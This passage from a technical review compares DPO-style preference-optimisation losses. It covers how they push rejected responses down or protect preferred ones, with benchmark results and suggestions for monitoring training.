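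Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, after its supervised fine-tuning, on about 209,000 pairs. They averaged results over three runs and 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO scored 41.99 on average, compared with 41.02 for DPO. The next-best method, TIS-DPO, which derives token weights from the probabilities of two contrasting models, scored 41.34. GAW-PO had the highest score on 8 of the 11 benchmarks.

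Two benchmarks account for most of the gain over DPO. The score rose from 45.45 to 49.81 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 21.36 to 24.78 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.3 points. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 33.26 to 29.76.

The stronger evidence comes from varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.002. At 0.002, the rejected score has to fall by 500 nats before the scaled margin reaches 1, so the downward push on that score hardly weakens as it falls. DPO did best at $\beta = 0.02$ and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO improved as $\beta$ fell, and its best average, 47.82 at $\beta = 0.002$, was higher than DPO's best.

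A smaller total penalty doesn't seem to explain this, because Dutulescu and colleagues report that random or uniform weights with the same average did worse. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ at every $\beta$, twenty times the rate Afanasyev and Iov used for DPO, so a lower rate might have kept DPO stable for longer.

### After a 30-nat fall

The methods differ most when a rejected response is already far below its reference probability. The table shows the direct pushes on a pair's two summed scores after the rejected score has fallen by 30 nats, with the preferred score unchanged and $\beta = 0.1$. The gate is the mean-based version. For GAW-PO, the weighted fall is half the actual fall, and the rejected push is an average over tokens.

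| Loss | Rejected response | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0047 down | 0.0047 up |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | less than $10^{-14}$ down | 0.048 up |
| MinorDPO | none | 0.050 up |
| Gated DPO, rejected perplexity 3.7 | 0.0047 down | 0.0047 up |
| Gated DPO, rejected perplexity 20 | 0.0033 down | 0.044 up |
| Cooling-Weighted DPO | down, fading to zero well below $\ell$ | up |
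| GAW-PO, average weight 0.5 | 0.0091 down | 0.018 up |
| Cal-DPO | up, towards 5 nats below the reference | up, towards 5 nats above the reference |
| SLIME | up for very unlikely tokens; others depend on the margin | up |

GAW-PO's downward push is about twice DPO's at this point, because its smaller weighted margin keeps the sigmoid factor from shrinking. Its benefit must therefore come from a better balance between the upward and downward pushes, and from its choice of tokens to penalise. Bounded-DPO and MinorDPO do stop the direct push, but updates from other pairs can still lower the response's score, and neither loss would raise it again.

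### Comparisons and tuning

Each method's developers also ran the baselines they compared it with. That makes the margins hard to compare, since small differences in learning rate or $\beta$ can matter as much as the change in the loss. Dutulescu and colleagues, for example, took the other methods' settings from the original papers or code, and used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO in their main comparison although DPO did better at 0.02 in their own tests. There appears to be no published comparison of Bounded-DPO, a gate, SLIME and GAW-PO on the same model and data.

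The methods also differ in how much tuning and computation they need. Bounded-DPO adds one setting and no measurable training time. The gates add two or three settings, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports less than 5 per cent extra training time. SLIME has seven settings to tune. GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours to compute, compared with 40 for a training run, but they can be reused for several runs.

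Some of these methods could be combined. Bounded-DPO limits the penalty according to how far a response has fallen from its reference probability, regardless of how unlikely it was at the start. A gate depends on how unlikely the response is now, and can stay open through a very large fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* gives a formula for a loss that multiplies Bounded-DPO's rejected term by the gate, but leaves testing it to future work. In principle, this loss would weaken the first pushes on responses that start out unlikely and nearly stop the push on any response that has fallen a long way.

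## Is it enough to protect the preferred response instead?

Most of the constraints described so far act on the rejected response. A simpler remedy leaves the downward push on that response unchanged and adds a term to the loss that keeps the preferred response's score from falling. Several developers of large models have chosen this remedy.

### A fixed weight next to a shrinking one

The usual way to do this is to add the NLL term to the DPO loss:

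$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,S_\theta(y^+)$$

Adding the NLL term increases the upward push on the preferred response's summed score to $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha$, but leaves the downward push on the rejected response at $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The DPO part shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant, so the NLL term eventually provides most of the upward push.

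Cho and colleagues argue that the NLL term dominates from the beginning. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, which they describe as common settings, it is at least ten times the DPO part at every margin, because $\sigma(-m)$ can't exceed one. They expect the model to overfit the preferred responses and drift from the reference model.

Their calculation assumes a summed score. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) used the same $\beta$ and $\alpha$ but divided the NLL term by response length. For a 200-token response, this makes the weight on the summed score 0.005. The table compares the two versions.

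| DPO margin (nats) | DPO part | NLL ÷ DPO part, summed | NLL ÷ DPO part, averaged over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 37 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 211 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 1,500 | 7.5 |

When the NLL term is averaged, it starts as a small correction and overtakes the DPO term at a margin of about 29 nats. A reported $\alpha$ is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it multiplies a sum or an average.

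The small version can still stop the preferred response from falling, though perhaps not immediately. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, where the gradients had lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the preferred score rises only if the NLL weight is more than a fifth of the DPO part. A weight of 0.005 isn't large enough until the margin reaches about 11 nats. At about 28 nats, the rejected score stops falling too, because raising the preferred response now lifts the similar rejected one as fast as DPO lowers it. The NLL term slows the rejected score's fall only if the gradients overlap.

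### Mathematics and science questions

Pang and colleagues tested the NLL term on reasoning problems with Llama 2 70B Chat. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each training problem and formed ten pairs, each with one solution that reached the correct final answer and one that didn't. After training on these pairs, they sampled new solutions from the updated model and trained again, using that model as the new reference. They used similar procedures for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for the competition problems in MATH.

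| Training | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with NLL term, all rounds | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Adding the NLL term to DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11 points with the same training pairs. Training on the preferred solutions before DPO did not produce this gain, so the term has to be applied while DPO lowers the probability of the rejected solutions.

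Using the rejected solutions also helped. Supervised training on the preferred solutions alone was 8 points worse than DPO with the NLL term, and it raised the scores of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the preferred ones. On MATH, though, DPO with the NLL term was only 0.9 points better than supervised training, a difference of 45 problems out of 5,000.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the NLL term works by preventing the fall in preferred solutions' scores seen under plain DPO on GSM8K. This explains the MATH results less well, because there the preferred solutions' scores rose slightly under plain DPO, but accuracy did not improve. The term may also help the model learn more from its correct solutions.

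New samples in each round probably contributed too. Two rounds of training gave 78.0 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, while one round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8. The current model assigns high probability to rejected solutions it has just generated, which should reduce the squeezing effect. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the NLL term is needed for responses from other sources.

### Protection against unseen responses

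Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) justify the NLL term theoretically in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. *Over-optimisation* means maximising an imperfect estimate of the reward to the point where the true quality of the responses falls. Preference data contains little information about responses unlike those in the dataset, so a learned reward may rate some of them far too highly.

Their solution is to assume the worst. They look for the model $\pi$ that does best against an adversary, who chooses the reward function $r$:

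$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y) - r(y^b)\big] - \eta\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is a response from the model and $y^b$ a response from a baseline distribution. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly the reward fits the preference data, and $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength. The adversary tries to give the model's responses low rewards, but is penalised for contradicting the data. Giving a low reward to a response that the data does not cover adds little to this penalty, so the model gains nothing by moving towards such responses.

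Under certain conditions on the reward functions, the maximum and minimum can swap places. The best model for a fixed reward is then the exact solution from which DPO starts, and its value is $\beta\log Z$. The baseline's reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, so $Z$ cancels again. What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^b)\big]$$

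If the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, this is DPO with an NLL term of weight $\alpha = \eta\beta$.

Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contains one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$, and never includes $c$, the worst response. DPO's loss is lowest whenever $b$ has a probability of zero and $a$ does not, so a model that produces $a$ and $c$ equally often is optimal. With the NLL term added, the loss is lowest only when $a$ has a probability of 1.

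That optimum also excludes every other good answer. For a real prompt, reaching it would mean memorising the preferred response word for word, which is the overfitting that Cho and colleagues fear. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a more useful guarantee for their method. As the number of comparisons $N$ grows, the method's shortfall against any model whose responses the data covers well shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the proof applies to exact solutions, and neural networks may not satisfy its conditions.

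They set $\eta$ to 0.005 in their experiments. The NLL part of the push is therefore 1 per cent of the DPO part at the start, and exceeds it only once $m$ passes 5.3, a margin of 53 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. Even with this small term, the preferred responses ended up with notably higher scores than under plain DPO.

Adding the NLL term to DPO improved answers modestly in models based on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the version with the term in 56 per cent of 150 comparisons with DPO for the Mistral model and 54 per cent for the Gemma model. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clear by itself. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for the Mistral model and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the Gemma model. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent and from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent, respectively.

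Other tests on general instruction-following suggest that too much protection hurts performance. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 for the supervised part of the loss and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the supervised part was already about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates on the original AlpacaEval for three models. Adding a supervised term to DPO raised the rate from 91.7 to 93.5 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but lowered it from 94.7 to 92.2 on Mistral 7B Instruct. On an OLMo 7B model that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, adding the term lowered the rate from 79.6 to 66.5. The model scored 58.2 per cent before preference training, so the term seems to have reduced the improvement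 rather than made the model worse. Open-ended questions have many good answers, so imitating the one in the dataset matters less than it does for a mathematics problem.

### A penalty for falling below the reference

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, protects the preferred response only when it needs protection. It adds a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,d(y^+) - d(y^-) - \lambda\max(0,\,-d(y^+))\big]\Big)$$

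When the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model ($d(y^+) \ge 0$), the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that level, each further nat of decline in $d(y^+)$ reduces the margin by $1+\lambda$ nats instead of one.

For example, suppose the preferred score has fallen by 5 nats and the rejected score by 15, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$. Under DPO, the margin is 10 nats and the loss is 0.31. The penalty subtracts 25 nats from the margin, which raises the loss to 1.70. The upward push on the preferred response is 0.49, compared with 0.027 under DPO.

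When the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, DPO-Positive's penalty also strengthens the downward push on the rejected response. The penalty makes the expression inside the sigmoid smaller, so the sigmoid factor grows and both pushes become stronger. In the example, the downward push on the rejected response is 0.082, three times DPO's.

Cho and colleagues object that lowering the rejected response's score alone can still reduce the loss to zero. This is true even when the penalty is active. In the example, a rejected score 30 nats below its reference value brings the expression inside the sigmoid back to zero, and any further fall reduces the loss below its starting value. The penalty makes a decline in the preferred score raise the loss by more, but a larger decline in the rejected score can always offset the increase.

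In practice, the much stronger upward push should keep the preferred score near its reference value, where it can stay while the rejected score continues to fall. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy network with four prompts, each with four possible responses. On one prompt, the preferred response's probability hardly changed, and on some prompts, responses outside the data gained probability. Adding the NLL term to DPO avoided this, because the term keeps pushing the preferred response up past its reference value.

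An experiment on a language model showed the opposite weakness. In a 100-epoch run with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, DPO-Positive raised the preferred score a little and kept the model close to the reference. The NLL term drove the preferred responses' probability towards one and the rejected responses' towards zero, and moved the model far from the reference. The model saw each pair a hundred times, which makes memorisation more likely than in an ordinary run.

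Neither DPO-Positive nor the NLL term beat DPO in every benchmark test. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO-Positive scored 26.5 on IFEval and 29.0 on GSM8K, compared with 25.3 and 27.5 for DPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly lower than DPO on IFEval. The NLL term gave small gains on IFEval with both models but a slightly lower GSM8K score. These are single runs, and most of the differences are about one point.

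### Trading margin for likelihood

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) helps the preferred response by multiplying the rejected response's term, $d(y^-)$, in DPO's loss by a factor $f$ between zero and one. The factor is the same for every pair.

In the example with gradients of lengths 2 and 3, the preferred score changes in proportion to $4 - 4.8f$ and the margin in proportion to $4.2f - 0.8$. Under DPO, where $f$ is 1, the preferred score falls by 0.8 and the margin grows by 3.4. If $f$ is lowered to 0.8, the preferred score rises by 0.16, but the margin grows by only 2.56. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the two gradients overlap, unless the overlap exceeds the squared length of the rejected gradient. The gradients overlapped in 71 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

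A factor below 1 also penalises a fall in both scores, which DPO allows. If both fall by 100 nats, DPO's margin is unchanged. With $f = 0.95$, the same fall reduces the scaled difference by 5 nats, so the loss rises. With $f = 1.05$, it increases the difference by 5 nats, so the loss decreases as both scores collapse. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

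Smaller factors made the preferred responses more likely and reduced the share of test pairs with a positive margin. A factor of 0.99 already made the preferred responses visibly more likely and left that share almost unchanged. The table shows MT-Bench scores for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Factor $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
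| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

At 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO, so protecting the preferred response can go too far. Closer to 1, the differences were small and didn't follow a steady pattern.

With $f$ at 0.95, perplexity on the test set's preferred responses was 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO, yet DPO-Shift's MT-Bench scores were no better than DPO's on either model. Making preferred responses much more likely therefore does not necessarily improve the answers a model writes. DPO-Shift did win a direct comparison with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and rated closeness to it as well as quality, which favours a model trained to stay near such answers.

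### What developers report

Cho and colleagues list Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) among the works that introduced the NLL term. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), Nemotron-4's training also constrained the DPO loss with the reward margin.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the NLL term a weight of 0.2, to preserve the format of the output and prevent the preferred responses' log-probability from falling. Meta also excluded special formatting tokens, such as those that end a response, from the DPO loss. When the loss included these tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suggests this happened because the preferred and rejected responses both contain them, so the loss pushes the probability of the same tokens up and down at once.

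Several reports from 2025 also add something to DPO to protect the preferred response:

- *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$ and an NLL weight of 0.2, which it calls crucial for performance. It also leaves out the tokens that end a response.
- *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), on a model that evaluates other models' answers, gives the NLL term a weight of 1, after trying 0.5 and 1.
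- *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), on a similar kind of model, adds the term with a small weight to prevent over-optimisation.
- *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, chose DPO-Positive after trying several methods. It cites evidence that DPO-Positive does better than DPO, particularly when the two responses differ by only a few edits.

Other developers average scores over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses DPO with averaged scores and $\beta = 5$, and its stated loss has no NLL term. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the OLMo models' DPO setting as length-normalised and uses $\beta = 5$ in its own run on OLMo 2 7B.

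Averaging removes a bias towards pairs of unequal length, but it doesn't protect either response. For two responses of 200 tokens, $\beta = 5$ on the averages is the same as $\beta = 0.025$ on the sums. The downward push on the rejected response therefore starts weaker than with the usual $\beta = 0.1$ but lasts about four times as long.

### Where the protection ends

Protecting the preferred response works best when the problem is that its probability falls. This can happen when the two responses in a pair are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the preferred one. It also matters in tasks with few correct answers, where probability lost by a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the NLL term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering out pairs of similar responses raised refusal rates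 further.

The NLL term protects only text that resembles the preferred response. In Ren's example of "I think" and "I don't believe", it makes "think" more likely after "I", but the squeezing after "I don't" continues. A larger $\alpha$ changes this only to the extent that learning the preferred response also affects predictions after "I don't". Correct steps in a wrong solution are also unprotected unless they appear in the preferred solution.

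Wang and colleagues' unconstrained contrastive loss cut accuracy on GSM8K by two-thirds, even though they combined it with supervised training on a reference solution. Pang and colleagues avoided such a drop with an NLL term on the model's own correct solutions, which may protect its usual way of writing better than a reference solution does. But they also used a much larger model and a learning rate nearly 30 times lower, so the choice of solutions may not explain the difference.

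Damage can also come from the preferred responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B lost ability on some tasks after length-normalised DPO with a supervised (NLL) term on the preferred responses, which were wordy analyses of about 200 words. If a model loses ability because it has learned to write that way, strengthening the NLL term would make the problem worse.

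## When is it useful to push rejected responses down?

Pushing rejected responses down can improve a model even when the preferred response also becomes less likely. Suppose that, for some prompt, the dataset's preferred response has a probability of 0.10, other good answers share 0.30 and bad answers share 0.60. Training then lowers the bad answers to 0.30 and the preferred response to 0.06. The other good answers now share 0.64, so the chance of a good answer has risen from 0.40 to 0.70. A constraint that kept the bad answers near their starting probability would have left the model giving a bad answer about 60 per cent of the time.

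### Likelihood and answer quality

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models that assign higher likelihood to preferred responses also give better answers. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six values of its main hyperparameter. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 433 prompts, along with answers from other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The win probability was the sigmoid of the trained model's reward minus the other model's.

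The best win probabilities usually came at middling average scores per token, not where the preferred score was highest and the rejected score lowest. When Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against the preferred score, a curve with a squared term had about 24 per cent less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26 per cent less for the larger. Any extra term improves the fit a little, but with the roughly 100 and 50 data points implied by their reported statistics, a meaningless one would have reduced the error by only about 1 per cent. However, many of the points are checkpoints from the same run, so they are not independent.

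Very large margins coincided with worse answers, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the single epoch on UltraFeedback. The learning rates were ten to twenty times the one Afanasyev and Iov used for DPO, so the decline might come later with a lower learning rate.

Models that assigned lower likelihood to the preferred responses gave more varied answers across prompts, which Shi and colleagues think helped them on unfamiliar requests. Those that assigned higher likelihood recalled facts better on two question-answering tests, so the best level may depend on what the model is for.

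These comparisons don't isolate the effect of likelihood, because the loss settings and the amount of training changed along with the scores. Adding an NLL term to DPO is a more direct test. The term barely affected answer quality when it barely changed the preferred response's score, and when it did raise that score, higher scores sometimes came with worse answers.

### Good answers that the model rarely gives

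In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared losses that push some responses down with losses that only raise good ones. They concluded that the downward push helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best answers.

In one test, the reward depended only on the answer's length. When the shortest answers were best, DPO shortened the model's answers much more than supervised training on the preferred responses did. When the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already tended to produce, the two methods did about equally well. Supervised training was enough to reinforce a common kind of answer, but it was slow to move the model away from one.

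The length test can't detect damage to the model's writing, because an empty answer gets the highest reward. But DPO also beat supervised training on two ordinary preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, where reward models scored the responses.

The preferred score fell when Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and rose when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They attribute the rise to Mistral's greater capacity and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which often match a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. Since the model and the dataset changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In a toy problem where only the number of prompts varied, the preferred score rose with few prompts and fell with many.

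When the two responses in a pair are distinct, pushing the rejected one down can also raise the preferred one's score, as the gradient entanglement formula shows. If the preferred gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 3, and the cosine between them is −0.2, their inner product is −1.2. The preferred score then rises by $5.2C$ in one step, compared with $4C$ from the upward push alone. Tajwar and colleagues prove a general version for preferred and rejected gradients that, on average, don't point in similar directions.

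*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems by only lowering the probability of wrong solutions. The chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts rose for every $k$ up to 256, and often matched or exceeded that of standard methods, which also raise the probability of correct solutions. Only raising the probability of correct solutions improved the first attempt but worsened results at large $k$, because the solutions became less varied.

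This is strong evidence that a model can learn from rejected responses, but the conditions were favourable. The model had written the solutions itself during training, so they were reasonably likely under the model, and an answer check had shown them to be wrong. A fixed preference dataset may contain responses that the model would never write, or good ones that narrowly lost a comparison.

### Early and late in a DPO run

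Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, a different team from the one behind the boundary constraint, studied what DPO's two pushes contribute over a whole run. They first trained a model and recorded its final answers to prompts it had not trained on. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether a small step using only one of the pushes would have made those final answers more likely. The calculation is an inner product of two gradients:

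$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the final answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is the part of the DPO loss that contains one push. That push moves the model towards the answers it will eventually give if $\delta$ is positive, and away from them if $\delta$ is negative. In direct checks, $\delta$ closely tracked the real effect of a single update.

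They applied this to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback. On other UltraFeedback prompts, the upward push on preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the downward push on rejected ones showed no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, which make similar requests but come from a different source, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the downward push moved it away. Later, the two swapped roles. On Qwen, this happened between steps 120 and 150, a little after the halfway point of training.

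The downward push therefore mainly shaped answers outside the training distribution, and only late in the run. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. However, a positive $\delta$ doesn't mean the answers improved, since the final answers may not be good. The squeezing effect could produce the same late pattern, because it makes whatever the model already favours more likely, and the final answers are made of the tokens the trained model favours most.

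Their win-rate tests measure quality more directly. In one, they trained the model without the downward push from the start and evaluated it during the early phase, when that push opposed the final answers. In the other, they took a model partway through DPO and continued training without the upward push. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, so each push was useful even while it opposed the final answers. The first test is more relevant here because DPO without its downward push is essentially DPO with the detached constraint.

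They also tried a schedule that starts with only the upward push and gradually shifts to only the downward push. On Qwen3-1.7B, several such schedules beat the supervised model in 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons, against 72 per cent for DPO. On Llama 3 8B, they won 70 to 78 per cent, against 67 per cent for DPO. These win rates are not corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

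The schedule's success is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. It omits the downward push early and phases out the upward push late, and each of these changes lowered win rates when made separately. A model might recover later from an early disadvantage, and a gradual change might do less harm than a sudden one. The results support some downward pressure during DPO but don't establish when it is best applied.

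### When DPO stops pushing too soon

DPO's downward push can be too weak when the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The push can then fade while the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls *premature satisfaction*.

In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats. Training has cut that lead to 1 nat, so the model still favours the wrong response, but DPO's sigmoid factor has already dropped to 0.119. With a neutral reference model, the factor would be 0.731, about six times as large. At the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the same weakening requires a lead of 30 nats in the reference model and 10 in the trained model. Gaps that large are plausible between long responses, but smaller ones have little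 effect on the factor.

The proposed remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference model's score difference $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}})$. The loss then treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response, and leaves other pairs unchanged. On UltraFeedback, about 45 per cent of training pairs had a negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ even under a Llama 3 8B model that had already had preference training. Some of these differences are probably negative because longer responses tend to get lower summed scores, rather than because of a real preference.

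With the same starting model and training settings, HyPO ranked 60.4 per cent of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9 per cent for DPO. HyPO's answers also won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, more than chance variation between prompts would explain. The paper's average relative improvement of 41 per cent over DPO also reflects a better reference model and a larger required margin. On the Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, and by 4.7 points without those two changes.

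HyPO strengthens the upward and downward pushes equally, so these results don't show that the rejected response in particular needed a stronger push. But they point to a risk in constraints that measure how far a response has fallen from its reference probability. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats. With Bounded-DPO at $\lambda = 0.5$, the downward push drops below a tenth of its initial strength once the response has fallen 3 nats, when the model still favours it by 27. MinorDPO stops pushing the response down as soon as it falls below its reference probability. In both cases, nearly all the remaining correction has to come from raising the preferred response.

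Pushing the rejected response down harder is harmful when the label is wrong. If the reference model correctly scored the "rejected" response higher, HyPO removes the protection that score gave against the wrong label. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* acknowledges that this could amplify label noise.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also adds a penalty that depends on the model's current ranking. It applies only while the trained model scores the rejected response above the preferred one, and it penalises a third response, which the reference model generates by choosing the most likely token at each step. Because that response consists of likely tokens, penalising it should limit squeezing, but the response may also be a perfectly good answer.

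### What decides whether the push helps

Four conditions seem to matter most. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | A downward push is more useful when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current model | the model would often write the rejected response | proved for a simple model; tests on language models also changed the style and errors of the responses |
| Difference within the pair | raising one response does little to raise the other | tested by grouping pairs by similarity, though response length may explain part of the result |
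| How wrong the response is | it contains little worth keeping | mostly inferred, with some support from methods that weight tokens separately |
| Length of training | the model has not yet passed its best point | tested in several studies, which found different stopping points |

A strong push is most useful when the model often writes the rejected response, the response is clearly bad, and it has little in common with the preferred one. For example, the rejected response might be a confident false claim and the preferred one a correction in quite different words. This combination is an inference from the separate conditions, and no published experiment appears to vary all four.

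In practice, the conditions often conflict. Garbled text is thoroughly wrong, but a competent model almost never writes it, so lowering its probability gains little and risks squeezing. The model may well write a solution with one wrong number, but most of that text is worth keeping, so training should mainly lower the probability of the wrong number.

Training length also affects whether the first condition holds. A rejected response that was likely at the start may be very unlikely after a thousand steps, so pushing it down can go from useful to harmful even if the data stays the same. Sampling new rejected responses from the current model avoids this, because the model still writes them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge-based loss) in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.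 Extra training eventually did harm under IPO too, even though its target margin is finite.

### What to watch during training

The training loss can't distinguish useful pressure from excessive pressure, and neither can the margin. Developers can learn more from these measurements, taken on prompts kept out of training:

- The preferred and rejected scores, recorded separately. A margin that grows because the preferred score rises means something different from one that grows while both scores fall.
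- The total of the two scores, which can fall a long way while the margin grows. If both scores are falling, probability is moving to responses outside the pair.
- The perplexity of several different good answers to each prompt, including some that the model wrote before training. In the example at the start of this section, the dataset's preferred response became less likely while the other good answers became more likely. If all of them become less likely, damage is a more probable explanation.
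- Samples from the model at the temperature its users will get, checked for correctness, repetition and unwanted changes such as fewer refusals. Only samples show what the model does after its own mistakes.

Shi and colleagues propose two further signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a fall in their entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. They attribute this pattern to a change in which tokens are most likely. With only two candidate tokens, for example, entropy is 0.72 bits when the preferred response's token has a probability of 0.8, rises to 1 bit at 0.5, and falls to 0.47 bits at 0.1, when the other token is more likely. Entropy also falls if the token that was originally most likely gains more probability,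 as in the squeezing effect, so the fall shows that predictions are narrowing but not which tokens are gaining.

The other sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while answers got worse, because probability was moving to tokens outside the top ten. A developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed this shift. Shi and colleagues warn that such a model may start to mix languages within an answer.

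They suggest stopping a run when entropy drops below a threshold, but offer this as a practical use of their findings rather than a tested rule. There is even less evidence for tracking the total of the two scores. The loss formulas show why the total can drift, but no study described here tested how well it predicts worse answers. The evidence is strongest for checking samples, since Chen and colleagues saw win rates fall while the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.
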